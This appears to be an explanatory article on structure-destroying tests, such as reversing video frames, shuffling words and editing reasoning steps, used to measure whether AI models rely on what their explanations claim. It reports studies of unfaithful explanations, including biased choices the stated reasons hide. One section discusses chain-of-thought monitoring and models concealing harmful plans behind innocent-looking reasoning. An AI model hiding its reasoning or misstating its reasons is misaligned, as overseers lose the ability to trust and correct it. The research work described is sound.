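# Destroying input structure to test whether models rely on what their explanations claim

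## Explanations, reliance and structure-destroying tests

A structure-destroying test breaks the arrangement of an AI model's input, or of the reasoning text the model writes, while keeping as much of the content as possible, and measures how the answer changes. Researchers shuffle the words of a sentence, rearrange the patches of an image, play a video backwards or falsify a line of a written argument to check whether a model relies on the reasons it gives. Current models explain their answers fluently, and the explanations often refer to structure, such as the order of events, the shape of an object or how one line of a calculation leads to the next.

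A model answers questions about short video clips. A user asks whether a man entered before or after a door opened. The model answers "after" and explains that the door opens first and then the man walks in. An experimenter then reverses the frames, so that the man backs out of the room and the door swings shut. The reversed clip no longer shows the door opening or the man coming in, yet the model gives the same answer and explanation.

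At the least, frame order did not decide the answer for this clip, since reversing the frames produced the same answer. The model may have relied on the general fact that doors open before people walk through them. It may have detected the reversal internally and still described the usual sequence. Or the clip may contain a second sufficient cue to the order, such as a visible clock (redundancy). A result from one clip is also weak evidence about other clips.

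The door example is invented, but real cases are similar. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Luo and Grauman, 2025) showed that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open video model, could describe a clip and its reversal with the same word, "ignite", although the two directions had opposite meanings. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model shown a reversed film of a burning candle described the candle as melting, although it visibly rebuilt itself. The paper also applied linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a fact from a model's internal activations, to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found two kinds of failure that look alike from outside the model. Some visual signals were hardly recoverable at any stage. Others were recoverable from the vision encoder but had faded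 to chance level by the late layers, which suggests that the model encoded them and its expectations then overrode them.

When disrupting the frame order doesn't change a model's answer, the question may be part of the reason. Xue and colleagues found that shuffling or reversing frames barely lowered another model's accuracy on several standard benchmarks, partly because many of the questions do not depend on order. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, measured this by question type. On questions about how an object's attributes change, shuffling the frames lowered the accuracy of two model families by 37 percentage points each. On questions about speed, it lowered their accuracy by only 5 points and 1 point, even though both did clearly better with the full video than with a single frame. Judging speed takes several frames, but their order matters little. An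 unchanged answer is therefore evidence about an explanation only if the question is order-dependent, meaning that nobody could determine the correct answer without the order, or that the correct answer changes when the order is reversed.

### Why reading the explanation is not enough

Four terms recur in this literature. A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step text a language model writes before its final answer. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reports what produced the answer. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Reliance* means that the answer causally depends on some feature of the input or of the reasoning text.

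Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the contrast between faithfulness and plausibility much of its present form in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Their example is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reflect nothing about how the system decided.

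A correct answer also does not show that the model relied on what its explanation claims, because most questions can be answered in several ways. The model has learned to imitate human explanations, so it is likely to give a sensible account of the door and the man however it reached its answer.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job, giving each a short list of good qualities. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in 85% of cases, age in 62% and gender in none. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. If age and skills had decided the choice, it should still have favored the 26-year-old. The explanations still never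 mentioned gender, so the swap revealed an influence that reading them could not.

Matton and colleagues build a measure of faithfulness on this idea. For each concept in a question (age, gender, skills), they edit that concept alone and measure how far the model's distribution of answers shifts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average shift over the possible edits is the concept's causal effect. They also measure how often the model's explanations name the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between causal effect and rate of mention. In the nursing example, gender lowers the score because it has a large effect but the explanations never mention it.

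A structure-destroying test applies the same logic to the arrangement of the input rather than the value of a concept. Reversal suits this test because it changes little besides the order. *Before It Fades (2026)* pairs each video with its reversed copy and notes that the two share the same frames and prompt, so any difference in the model's internal states comes from the altered order. Someone who only reads an explanation cannot hold everything else fixed in this way.

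Intervention can provide evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing such a test does not show that the explanation is faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) gave 15 leading models of the time 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, in the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. Given the reverse question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again in 126 of 200 runs. Each argument could seem plausible alone, but the two cannot both come from one stable rule. Such inconsistent pairs made up 13.5% of the total for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking,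 both of which write long chains of thought. Arcuschin and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model can pass if its stated reasons are the real ones or if its hidden reasons happen to produce consistent answers. They also allow that the two wordings may lead a model to recall different facts, though they find evidence of a bias toward one answer before the reasoning starts.

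### The input and the explanation have separate structures

Experimenters can break structure in two different places, and the results answer different questions.

These tests can destroy structure in either the input or the explanation. Input structure includes the order of words, the layout of image patches and the sequence of frames. An explanation may contain a claim about this structure, such as "the door opens first", and scrambling the input tests whether the answer depends on what the claim describes. A chain of thought has premises, intermediate results and a conclusion, and the answer should depend on these steps. To test this, the experimenter leaves the question and video unchanged, deletes or falsifies a step, and has the model answer from the altered text.

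A model can rely on the input structure its explanation describes without relying on the explanation itself, and vice versa. Suppose a video model writes, "The door opens early in the clip and the man appears later, so he entered after it opened." The model might have taken the order from the frames and settled on "after" before writing anything, in which case the written steps describe the right evidence but don't affect the answer. Or it might write "the door opens early" whatever the clip shows, then derive the answer from that sentence alone. Reversing the frames would change the answer only in the first case, and editing the written steps would change it only in the second.

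Readers cannot easily tell whether a written reasoning step affects the model's answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut a model's chain of thought after each step, let the model continue 50 times from each cut, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They measured a step's importance by how much adding it changed that frequency. In one geometry solution, the model wondered in two different steps whether it had made an error. Adding one step had no effect, while adding the other, which uncovered a sign error in the position of a point, raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Language models acting as judges identified the important steps from the text better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the measurements allowed.

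In the same experiments, 61% of a small Qwen3 model's responses with thinking mode on were more likely than not to end correctly at every point from the first step onward, up from 24% with it off. Du and colleagues take this to mean that thinking mode helps mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. This goes somewhat beyond what they measured. Each of the 50 continuations contained fresh reasoning, so a high success rate from the first step shows that the outcome was predictable, but the model may still have needed the text to reach it. Researchers can test whether it did by damaging the text.

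### Accuracy drop and answer-change rate

The simplest measure is the *accuracy drop*, which is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the perturbed ones. The *answer-change rate* is the share of items for which the model's answer changes after perturbation. Computing it requires no answer key, only the model's original and perturbed answers paired by item.

Imagine ten multiple-choice questions about videos. The experimenter shuffles the frames and scores both versions against the original key.

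| Number of questions | Original frames | Shuffled frames | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | right | no |
| 2 | right | wrong | yes |
| 2 | wrong | right | yes |
| 1 | wrong | wrong, but a different option | yes |

Accuracy is seven out of ten in both conditions, so the accuracy drop is zero, but five of the ten answers have changed. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that shuffling made no difference to this model.

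For such cases, Liang and He (2026), in *REEL*, define *Loss* as the share of items that go from right to wrong and *Gain* as the share that go from wrong to right. The accuracy drop is Loss minus Gain. Liang and He call the sum of Loss and Gain *Flip*, which is the share of items whose right-or-wrong status changes. In the table, Loss and Gain are both 20%, so Flip is 40%. The answer-change rate is 50% because it also counts the question on which the model swapped one wrong option for another. With a fixed answer key, the accuracy drop cannot exceed Flip, and Flip cannot exceed the answer-change rate.

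Cancellation on this scale happens in practice. Liang and He compared a model that answered from the frames of a video with the same model answering from its own written notes on those frames. For InternVL3-8B on one benchmark, Loss was 13.5% and Gain 15.2%, so accuracy moved by less than two points while 28.7% of the questions changed status. In *Rethinking Video Agents (2026)*, the model could request further looks at the video before settling on an answer. Qwen 3.7 Flash corrected 250 of its earlier errors this way and overturned 250 of its earlier correct answers, so its accuracy did not change. Neither experiment destroyed any structure, but gains and losses can cancel in the same way when a video is shuffled.

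The answer-change rate can also mislead in the other direction, because answers change for reasons unrelated to structure. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, ran the same models twice on identical input and found that 2.3% of answers changed for Qwen3-VL and 3.7% for Qwen2.5-VL, because of small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations. Harmless changes to the input altered far more answers. Two standard ways of picking evenly spaced frames, which differ only in where the first frame falls, led Qwen2.5-VL to give different answers on 23.6% of questions, while accuracy differed by 0.7 points. So if shuffling the frames changed a fifth of this model's answers, that alone would be poor evidence that it relies on order. A better test compares shuffling with a perturbation of similar size that keeps the frames in order.

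Reversal needs more care with the answer key, because reversing an order-dependent item may change the right answer. If it does, a model that repeats its original answers can still score perfectly against the old key, even though those answers are now wrong. Rahman therefore scores each answer against both the forward and the reversed key, which separates a model that follows the reversed events from one that is merely confused by the reversal. *VisualFLIP (2026)* uses two measures for pairs of images whose correct answers differ, and both work equally well for reversed videos. *Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs with both answers right. The *collapse rate* is the share of pairs with identical answers to both versions, counted only among pairs with at least one right answer. On two-option questions, a model that ignores order and always gives the same answer to a clip and its reversal gets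 exactly one of each pair right. Its accuracy is 50%, which might pass for weak ability, but its pair accuracy is zero and its collapse rate is 100%.

### Reading reasoning text to oversee AI systems

Whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning matters most to people who read that reasoning as a safeguard. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argued that models that reason in human language give overseers an unusual opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave before the models act on it. The paper called this method imperfect and possibly fragile. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that developers now commonly have one language model review another's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

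Such a monitor does not need complete faithfulness. A chain of thought that leaves out half of what went on inside the model is still useful if it mentions the plan to delete the logs. The danger is a model that can work out a harmful plan without writing it down, while producing innocent text. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two of the likely causes, which are how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI has so far relied on reading chains of thought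 as part of its safety case, but it expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. A reader may not notice the change, because a model that no longer needs its written steps may still write them, and they may look the same.

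## Turning a stated reason into a prediction that can fail

Suppose a model answers that a man entered after a door opened, and its stated reason is that the door moves first in the clip. To test that reason, an experimenter has to turn it into a prediction that an experiment could prove wrong. The design has five steps: extract the claim from the explanation, name the structure it depends on, choose a perturbation that breaks that structure and little else, select items whose answers depend on order, and write down the predicted result before running the experiment. An experimenter who starts from a convenient perturbation, such as shuffling all the frames, can easily end up testing a claim that wasn't in the explanation.

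### The claim and the structure it depends on

Some explanations cannot be tested. "The overall context suggests he came in later" fits any result, whereas "the door opens before he appears" names a condition that an experimenter can change. The difference also matters to human readers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants guessed how a model would answer a follow-up question, before and after seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanation helped most when it stated an explicit criterion that applied to the follow-up question. Sometimes it made a correct guess worse because the participant relied on a plausible detail that did not determine the model's answer.

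Claims are hard to extract reliably when models word them freely. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models recommend a financial advisor and name the three factors that most influenced the choice. When the models used their own words, the factor in a given position changed about 93% of the time on a repeat of the same question, compared with 24% when they had to pick from a fixed list of factor names. A fixed list stops paraphrases from counting as changes, but it also makes a model pick three factors it might not have mentioned on its own.

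Another option is to have a second language model read each explanation. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used one to decide whether explanations mentioned an object that the researchers had removed from an image. In a manual check of 141 examples, it was right in 92%. Errors at that rate can hide a difference of a few percentage points. An explanation can also mention something without claiming that it influenced the answer. For example, "The door opens and he walks in, but his wet coat is what tells me he came from outside" mentions the order of events but gives the wet coat as the reason.

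The next step is to specify which structure the claim depends on. The claim about the door concerns the order of two events. Reversing the whole clip changes that order, but it also turns opening into closing and entering into leaving. A closer test would cut the clip in two and swap the parts, so that the motion within each part still runs forward. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds video pairs this way, joining two action segments in both orders. If the model had instead claimed that the man is walking in rather than out, the claim would depend on the direction of motion, and reversing the clip would be the right test.

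### What each perturbation preserves

| Perturbation | What survives | What breaks | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Every element, next to its old neighbors | Direction | Often the opposite one |
| Full shuffling | Every element | Order and most neighboring pairs | Usually none |
| Swapping neighbors | Every element, close to its old position | Order at short range | Often unchanged if the claim concerns distant events |
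| Swapping long blocks | Every element and the order inside each block | Order of the blocks | The opposite one if the claim concerns those blocks |
| Deletion | The order of what remains | The content of one part, and often the length | None, or unchanged if another part carries the same information |
| Replacement | Length and format | The content of one part | Known in advance if the replacement is well chosen |

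A reversed video often shows something that could happen, such as a door closing, but a reversed sentence is usually nonsense. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) asked crowd workers whether altered sentences still made sense. The workers rejected 96% of the reversed sentences and 94% of the shuffled ones, compared with 8% of the originals. Reversing words therefore works much like shuffling them, and usually leaves no correct answer. A video's soundtrack can also reveal the direction of time, so Sethuraman and colleagues removed the audio from all their forward and reversed clips.

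Shuffles also differ in strength. Kendall's tau, a common measure of this, is the share of pairs of items still in their original order minus the share now in the opposite order. It is 1 for the original sequence, −1 for a full reversal and about 0 on average for a random shuffle. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) uses it to place original, locally shuffled, fully shuffled and reversed sentences on one scale, and *The Shape of Time* (2026) uses it to grade shuffled video frames.

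However, tau can miss the damage that matters. If ten words are numbered 1 to 10, moving the second half in front of the first gives a tau of −0.11, which looks like a thorough shuffle, even though eight of the nine original steps from one word to the next survive. Swapping each neighboring pair (2, 1, 4, 3 and so on) breaks all nine steps, but the tau of 0.78 makes the change look mild. *Local Structure Matters Most* (2021) found that most published reorderings had disturbed the global order of a text while leaving much of its local structure intact. The follow-up, *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022), varied the two separately, by flipping neighbors or by shuffling whole phrases. An experimenter should report the kind of disturbance that the claim is about, such as a change in the order of two events when the claim is about which came first.

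Deletion and replacement change content, so they suit claims about a particular item better than claims about arrangement. Deletion also leaves a gap, which can itself influence a model. Pawar and colleagues therefore preferred to replace a client's age or income with a very different valid value rather than write "unknown" in the field. In a comparison on two models, replacing the factor that the model had ranked first changed the decision 62% of the time, and writing "unknown" did so 53% of the time.

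Editing tools can introduce unintended changes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* removed objects with an image-editing model and also ran 500 pictures through the same editor with instructions to change nothing. When Qwen3.5-9B answered before explaining, removing an object changed 9.4% of its answers, while the edits meant to change nothing changed 3.6%. More than a third of the apparent effect of removing objects could therefore have come from the editing process itself.

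### Choosing the items and writing down the prediction

A prediction about order can fail informatively only on items whose correct answer depends on order. Actions with natural opposites are one source of such items. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) uses opening and closing, putting and taking, and turning on and off, so the correct answer for the reversed clip is known without new labels. People should still check the clips. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* had people check that both versions of a clip had the same content, that no other relevant cue had changed, and that each version had one clear answer. It discarded any pair that failed a check. The selection should not depend on whether the tested model's answers changed, since that would predetermine the result.

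Yang, Min and colleagues (2026) checked their selection of order-sensitive items in *INFACT* by also disrupting the frame order on items they had judged not to depend on it. The disruption overturned 20.5% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers on the order-sensitive items and 4.5% on the others. The labels were therefore informative overall, although this does not show that every item was well chosen.

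The experimenter then has to choose among three predictions:

- The answer should flip. This applies when the altered input has a definite and different correct answer, and only that answer counts as a success. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) measures the share of changed predictions under reversal that land on the opposite action, such as "pulling" instead of "pushing". A model that moves from "pushing" to "lifting" has reacted to the reversal without following it.
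- The answers should fall to chance. This applies when the perturbation removes the needed information and the model still has to pick an option. Gupta and colleagues expected a reliable model to agree with its original answers only at the random rate, and with low confidence.
- The answer should become "cannot tell". This is the most natural response to a shuffled clip, but the model needs to have that option. It should have it for the original clips as well, so that the extra option is not itself a difference between the conditions.

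A model without evidence may not guess evenly, so its chance of repeating its original answer to a yes-or-no question may not be 50%. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 80% of the original questions and also says "yes" 80% of the time when it is guessing. It will repeat its original answer on 68% of the items by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An experimenter who expected 50% would wrongly conclude that some information had survived. Yang and colleagues use a score that counts any departure from the correct original answer after shuffling or reversal as sensitivity to time. That score cannot distinguish a model that followed the reversed events from one that started guessing.

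Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, show why the prediction should include what a model would do if it ignored the input. They gave three vision-language models videos of a droplet falling past a ruler and asked for its speed. Relabeling the ruler so that each mark stands for twice the distance should double the reported speed. If the speed doesn't change, the model might be ignoring the ruler or the entire video. Resizing the whole frame can distinguish these cases, which a bigger change to the labels cannot do. A model that tracks the droplet but ignores the ruler would report a different speed after resizing, but one that ignores the entire video would not.

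They also calculated in advance that a model could get the ruler's scale right at most one third of the time without looking at the ruler, because three versions of the labels appeared equally often. The models were right in 0 of 243, 1 of 240 and 0 of 243 cases, and mostly repeated round numbers such as 1 millimeter per mark.

In a further test, Khanbayov and colleagues gave the models the scale as text. They predicted in writing beforehand that a model able to convert distances would follow a change in the stated scale and keep its answer when the frame was resized. None of the three models did both. Doubling the scale exactly doubled Qwen3-VL's median answer, but its answers also changed when the frame was resized. Without a written prediction, it would have been tempting to report only the doubling.

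In the door example, a complete prediction might read: "Swapping the two events will change the answer from 'after' to 'before', and will do so more often when the explanation cites the order of events than when it does not. A similar edit that preserves the order will change few answers."

### Testing the model and testing its reasons

Most studies that destroy structure never use the middle sentence of that prediction, because they alter the input and score the answers without checking the model's explanations. Yang and colleagues tested 14 video models this way. A low score in such a study shows that a model neglects order on those questions. But the score would be the same whether the model always cited order or never mentioned it, so it does not test the model's stated reasons.

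Testing a stated reason requires measuring, on the same items, both how much a feature changes the answer and whether the explanation gives that feature as a reason. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) did this by inserting a word into the input and correlating the change in the model's predicted probabilities with whether the explanation mentioned the word. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why this is needed. Qwen2.5-72B was asked whether a description of a man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building implied that he was outdoors. It gave a probability of 99.8% to "neutral", meaning that the text does not settle the matter. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave 94% to "yes". The new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention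 "greyish".

### Comparing measured effects with implied effects

Matton and colleagues call their version of this comparison *causal concept faithfulness*. It is the correlation, introduced in the previous section, between each concept's measured effect on the answers and the effect that the explanations imply. The measured effect is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over the possible answers of p × log(p/q), where p is an answer's probability after the edit and q is its probability before. It is zero when the probabilities don't change. The implied effect is the probability that an explanation cites the concept as an influence, averaged over the original question and its edited versions. For gender in the nursing example, the raw frequencies give a measured effect of about 0.42 (with natural logarithms) and an implied effect of zero. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

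GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, wrote the edited versions and judged which concepts the explanations treated as influential. Some edits replaced a concept's value and others removed it. The researchers collected 50 responses to each version. Because that sample gives a noisy estimate of the distribution of answers, they used a statistical model that pools information across similar concepts and questions.

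One question, designed to bring out social bias, describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model must say which man is generally incompetent or answer "undetermined".

| Concept | GPT-3.5: measured / implied | GPT-4o: measured / implied | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: measured / implied |
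|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the men performed | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| Activity they signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations never cited the men's wealth, which strongly affected its answer, and always cited their tasks, which hardly did. On the original question, all three models almost always chose "undetermined", and the two GPT models' explanations cited the ambiguity of the description. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help, although the description was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that makes models cautious about social groups, an influence the explanations did not mention.

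Across 30 questions of this type, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 0.30. For one patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment, but Claude's explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

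The ranking of the models is less certain than these examples. The 90% intervals overlap widely. On the social questions, they run from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. In tests that inserted words, Siegel and colleagues also found the opposite trend across 75 models, with larger and more capable models consistently more faithful. A correlation can also mislead when no concept matters much, so it is best read alongside the measured effects. Claude scored 0.45 on the bake-sale question even though all three measured effects were 0.03, which left almost no differences for its explanations to reflect. The pooled statistical model probably pulled that score toward Claude's results on other questions.

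### Removing what the model cited

Matton and colleagues used free text to infer what a model claimed to rely on. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, trained small video models to state their evidence in a machine-readable form. Each written reasoning step contained a sub-question, an intermediate answer, a time span and a box marking a region of the picture. If the answer depends on the cited regions, hiding them should change the answer more often than hiding other regions of the same size.

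The researchers therefore ran the model on each question three times. In the first run, they used the intact video and recorded the boxes the model cited. In the second, they blacked out those boxes. In the third, they instead blacked out boxes of the same sizes at random positions on the same frames, because a black rectangle can disturb a model wherever it falls. The model wrote new reasoning each time, but the researchers scored only its answer. Among the answers that were correct on the intact video, they measured the share that became wrong in each altered run. They call the difference between the two shares the *cite gap*.

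They used two benchmarks. CLEVRER asks about collisions between simple objects, and NExT-QA asks about events in real videos, such as what a baby does as a dog walks away.

| Material removed | Answers lost | Answers lost with the same-size control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER: cited boxes (five models) | 9.7% | 4.5% | 5.3 points |
| NExT-QA: cited boxes (five models) | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.3 points |
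| NExT-QA: named people and objects, on every frame (two models) | 10.2% | 5.5% | 4.7 points |

The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates. A single model also showed the contrast between the benchmarks, with a gap of 8.9 points on CLEVRER and 0.3 on NExT-QA.

The answers hardly depended on the regions the citations marked, but an ordinary check of the citations would have missed this because they mostly pointed to relevant things. On NExT-QA, about 60% of the cited boxes matched where an object detector found the named person or object, compared with under 20% of random boxes.

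The last row of the table suggests a reason. The people and objects that the models named were visible in 14 of the 16 frames on average, while a citation covered about two, so a model that lost the cited view could find the same thing in other frames. When the researchers hid every appearance, a clear gap opened. Testing the claim "I looked at the dog" requires a different perturbation from testing "I looked at the dog in this frame", so researchers need to name the structure a claim refers to before choosing how to break it.

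The choice of control also mattered. One model, trained only on NExT-QA reasoning, had a gap of 3.0 points on CLEVRER, although its boxes mostly missed the objects it named. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy kept only the cases where the random boxes covered another object, the gap shrank to 0.7 points, with an interval that included zero. The original gap was mostly due to the difference between hiding an object and hiding empty background.

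These tests measure reliance on the evidence that the reasoning names, not on the reasoning itself. Models trained to answer without written reasoning depended on the annotated evidence in CLEVRER about as much as models that wrote out their reasoning. The test also removes content rather than disrupting its arrangement. To test claims about order, one could swap the two events that an explanation names and compare the effect with that of swapping two other events of similar length in the same clip.

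Comparing cited with uncited material also works on text, and for much larger models. Pawar and colleagues tested eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, changing one factor at a time and counting how often the decision changed. In 58% of the advisor recommendations, some uncited factor changed the decision more often than the weakest of the three cited ones. The figure was 26% when the models rated the risk of a prompt, where they had at most four factors to choose from instead of 18. In the risk task, the models cited attempts to bypass a model's safeguards more often than any other factor, but outright harmful requests had more influence on the ratings.

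### An example with 200 questions

Suppose a model correctly answers 200 two-option questions about video clips. Reversing each clip makes the other option correct, so the experimenter predicts that all 200 answers will flip. Before reversing the clips, the experimenter also records which of the model's explanations give the order of events as a reason.

| Original explanation | Answer flips | Answer stays | Total | Flip rate |
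|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites order | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
| Does not cite order | 18 | 32 | 50 | 36% |
| All | 78 | 122 | 200 | 39% |

The overall flip rate is 39%, so the model follows the reversed events on a minority of the items at best. A model that guessed on every reversed clip would flip about half of its answers. The overall rate gives no information about the explanations. Comparing answers whose explanations cite order with those whose explanations don't shows that the first group is only four percentage points more likely to flip, so citing order barely predicts reliance on it.

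Another model could have the same overall flip rate but explanations that are much more informative about which answers depended on order. If 75 of the 150 answers with order-citing explanations flipped (50%) and only 3 of the other 50 did (6%), the total would again be 78.

Siegel and colleagues treat this as a classification problem, using the explanation to predict whether the feature mattered. In the first table, the explanation cites order for 77% of the answers that flipped (60 of 78) and 74% of those that stayed the same (90 of 122). The phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between citing order and flipping, is 0.04, compared with 0.39 for the second model. The AUROC is 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half.

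These figures are rough because the smaller group has only 50 explanations. A 95% interval for the four-point difference runs from about −11 to +19 points. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a moderate link between citing order and relying on it, but it does rule out one as strong as the second model's 44-point difference.

Other measures give the same table much higher scores. An older one is the share of flipped answers whose explanations cited the feature, which is 77% here. Siegel and colleagues prove that a model can score perfectly on this measure with explanations that carry no information, for instance by repeating the whole input every time. A related measure counts an item as a failure only if the answer flips and the explanation omits the feature. It gives 91% here, because only 18 of the 200 items fail. On real images, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought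 Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* found average scores between 0.90 and 0.95 on that measure for eight open models, while the correlation between an object's effect and its mention averaged between 0.13 and 0.30.

The comparison also needs enough explanations that do not cite the feature. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) sorted frontier models' stated reasons for their decisions and then made targeted changes with a predicted effect. When a model had cited expected value, its decision moved in the predicted direction in 59% of cases for o3 and 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. But between 92% and 100% of the rationales at the first stage of the task cited expected value, so citing it could not distinguish the decisions that depended on it from the rest.

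## Shuffling the words of a text

The usual test on text puts the words of a sentence in random order and compares the model's answers before and after. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) used a model that had correctly judged two questions about marijuana and cancer to be duplicates. They shuffled one of the questions, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?", into "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?", and the model still judged the pair to be duplicates. How much such a result shows depends on how the experimenter shuffled the words and whether the task required word order.

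### Choosing how to shuffle

An experimenter can shuffle single words, runs of several words (n-grams), or subwords, the pieces that language models split less common words into. Larger units leave more of the original phrases intact. Shuffling the marijuana question in runs of three words gave "lung cancer marijuana give you How can smoking?", from which a reader can almost reconstruct the original question.

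Studies also differ on how many words must move. Pham and colleagues accepted any order that differed from the original, so some words could stay where they were. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) required every word to move. A much milder version swaps two nouns and keeps the grammar.

A ten-word sentence has more than 3.6 million possible orders, and a model may keep its original answer under one order but change it under another. Pham and colleagues therefore averaged over 10 random shuffles, and Sinha and colleagues used 100 for each item.

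The most important choice is when to shuffle the words, because each stage tests something different. Shuffling them at test time shows whether a finished model needs word order to answer. Shuffling them within the examples for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to one task, shows whether a model can learn that task without word order. Shuffling them in the text for pretraining, the initial training on a large general corpus, shows whether the model's broader knowledge of language depends on word order.

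### Which tasks survive

Pham and colleagues shuffled words at test time. They used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three language models of the same family that read a whole text at once and, after fine-tuning, output a label. The tasks came from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. For each task, they kept only items that the model had answered correctly, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items, so accuracy started at 100% and chance was 50%. They then reordered the words in one sentence per item and left any other text unchanged. Their *word-order sensitivity* score is the accuracy lost divided by 50 percentage points, so 0 means no loss and 1 means a fall to chance.

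| Task | Words shuffled | Three-word runs shuffled | Two nouns swapped | Sensitivity (words shuffled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 56.4% | 71.8% | 0.99 |
| RTE: does one text follow from another? | 75.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% | 0.49 |
| QQP: are two questions duplicates? | 83.2% | 89.0% | 86.9% | 0.34 |
| MRPC: are two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9% | 89.4% | 96.5% | 0.32 |
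| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 84.0% | 90.6% | 97.8% | 0.32 |
| QNLI: does a passage answer a question? | 89.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 0.21 |

Accuracy collapsed only on the grammar task. Unchanged answers on film reviews are not a serious fault, because "thrilling" suggests a positive review wherever it appears. The results on duplicate questions are more troubling. A model that classified shuffled questions as nonsense could have answered "not a duplicate" every time and scored 50%, but the models still scored 83%. They also kept 87% of their answers after noun swaps, which can produce a question as different as "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?"

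These models gave labels without reasons, but Pham and colleagues explained their predictions with LIME, a tool that scores each word by how much the model's confidence falls when that word is hidden. On four of the six tasks, shuffling barely changed the scores. Such scores can show that the word "cancer" mattered to a prediction, but they can't show that its position did.

### Permutation acceptance

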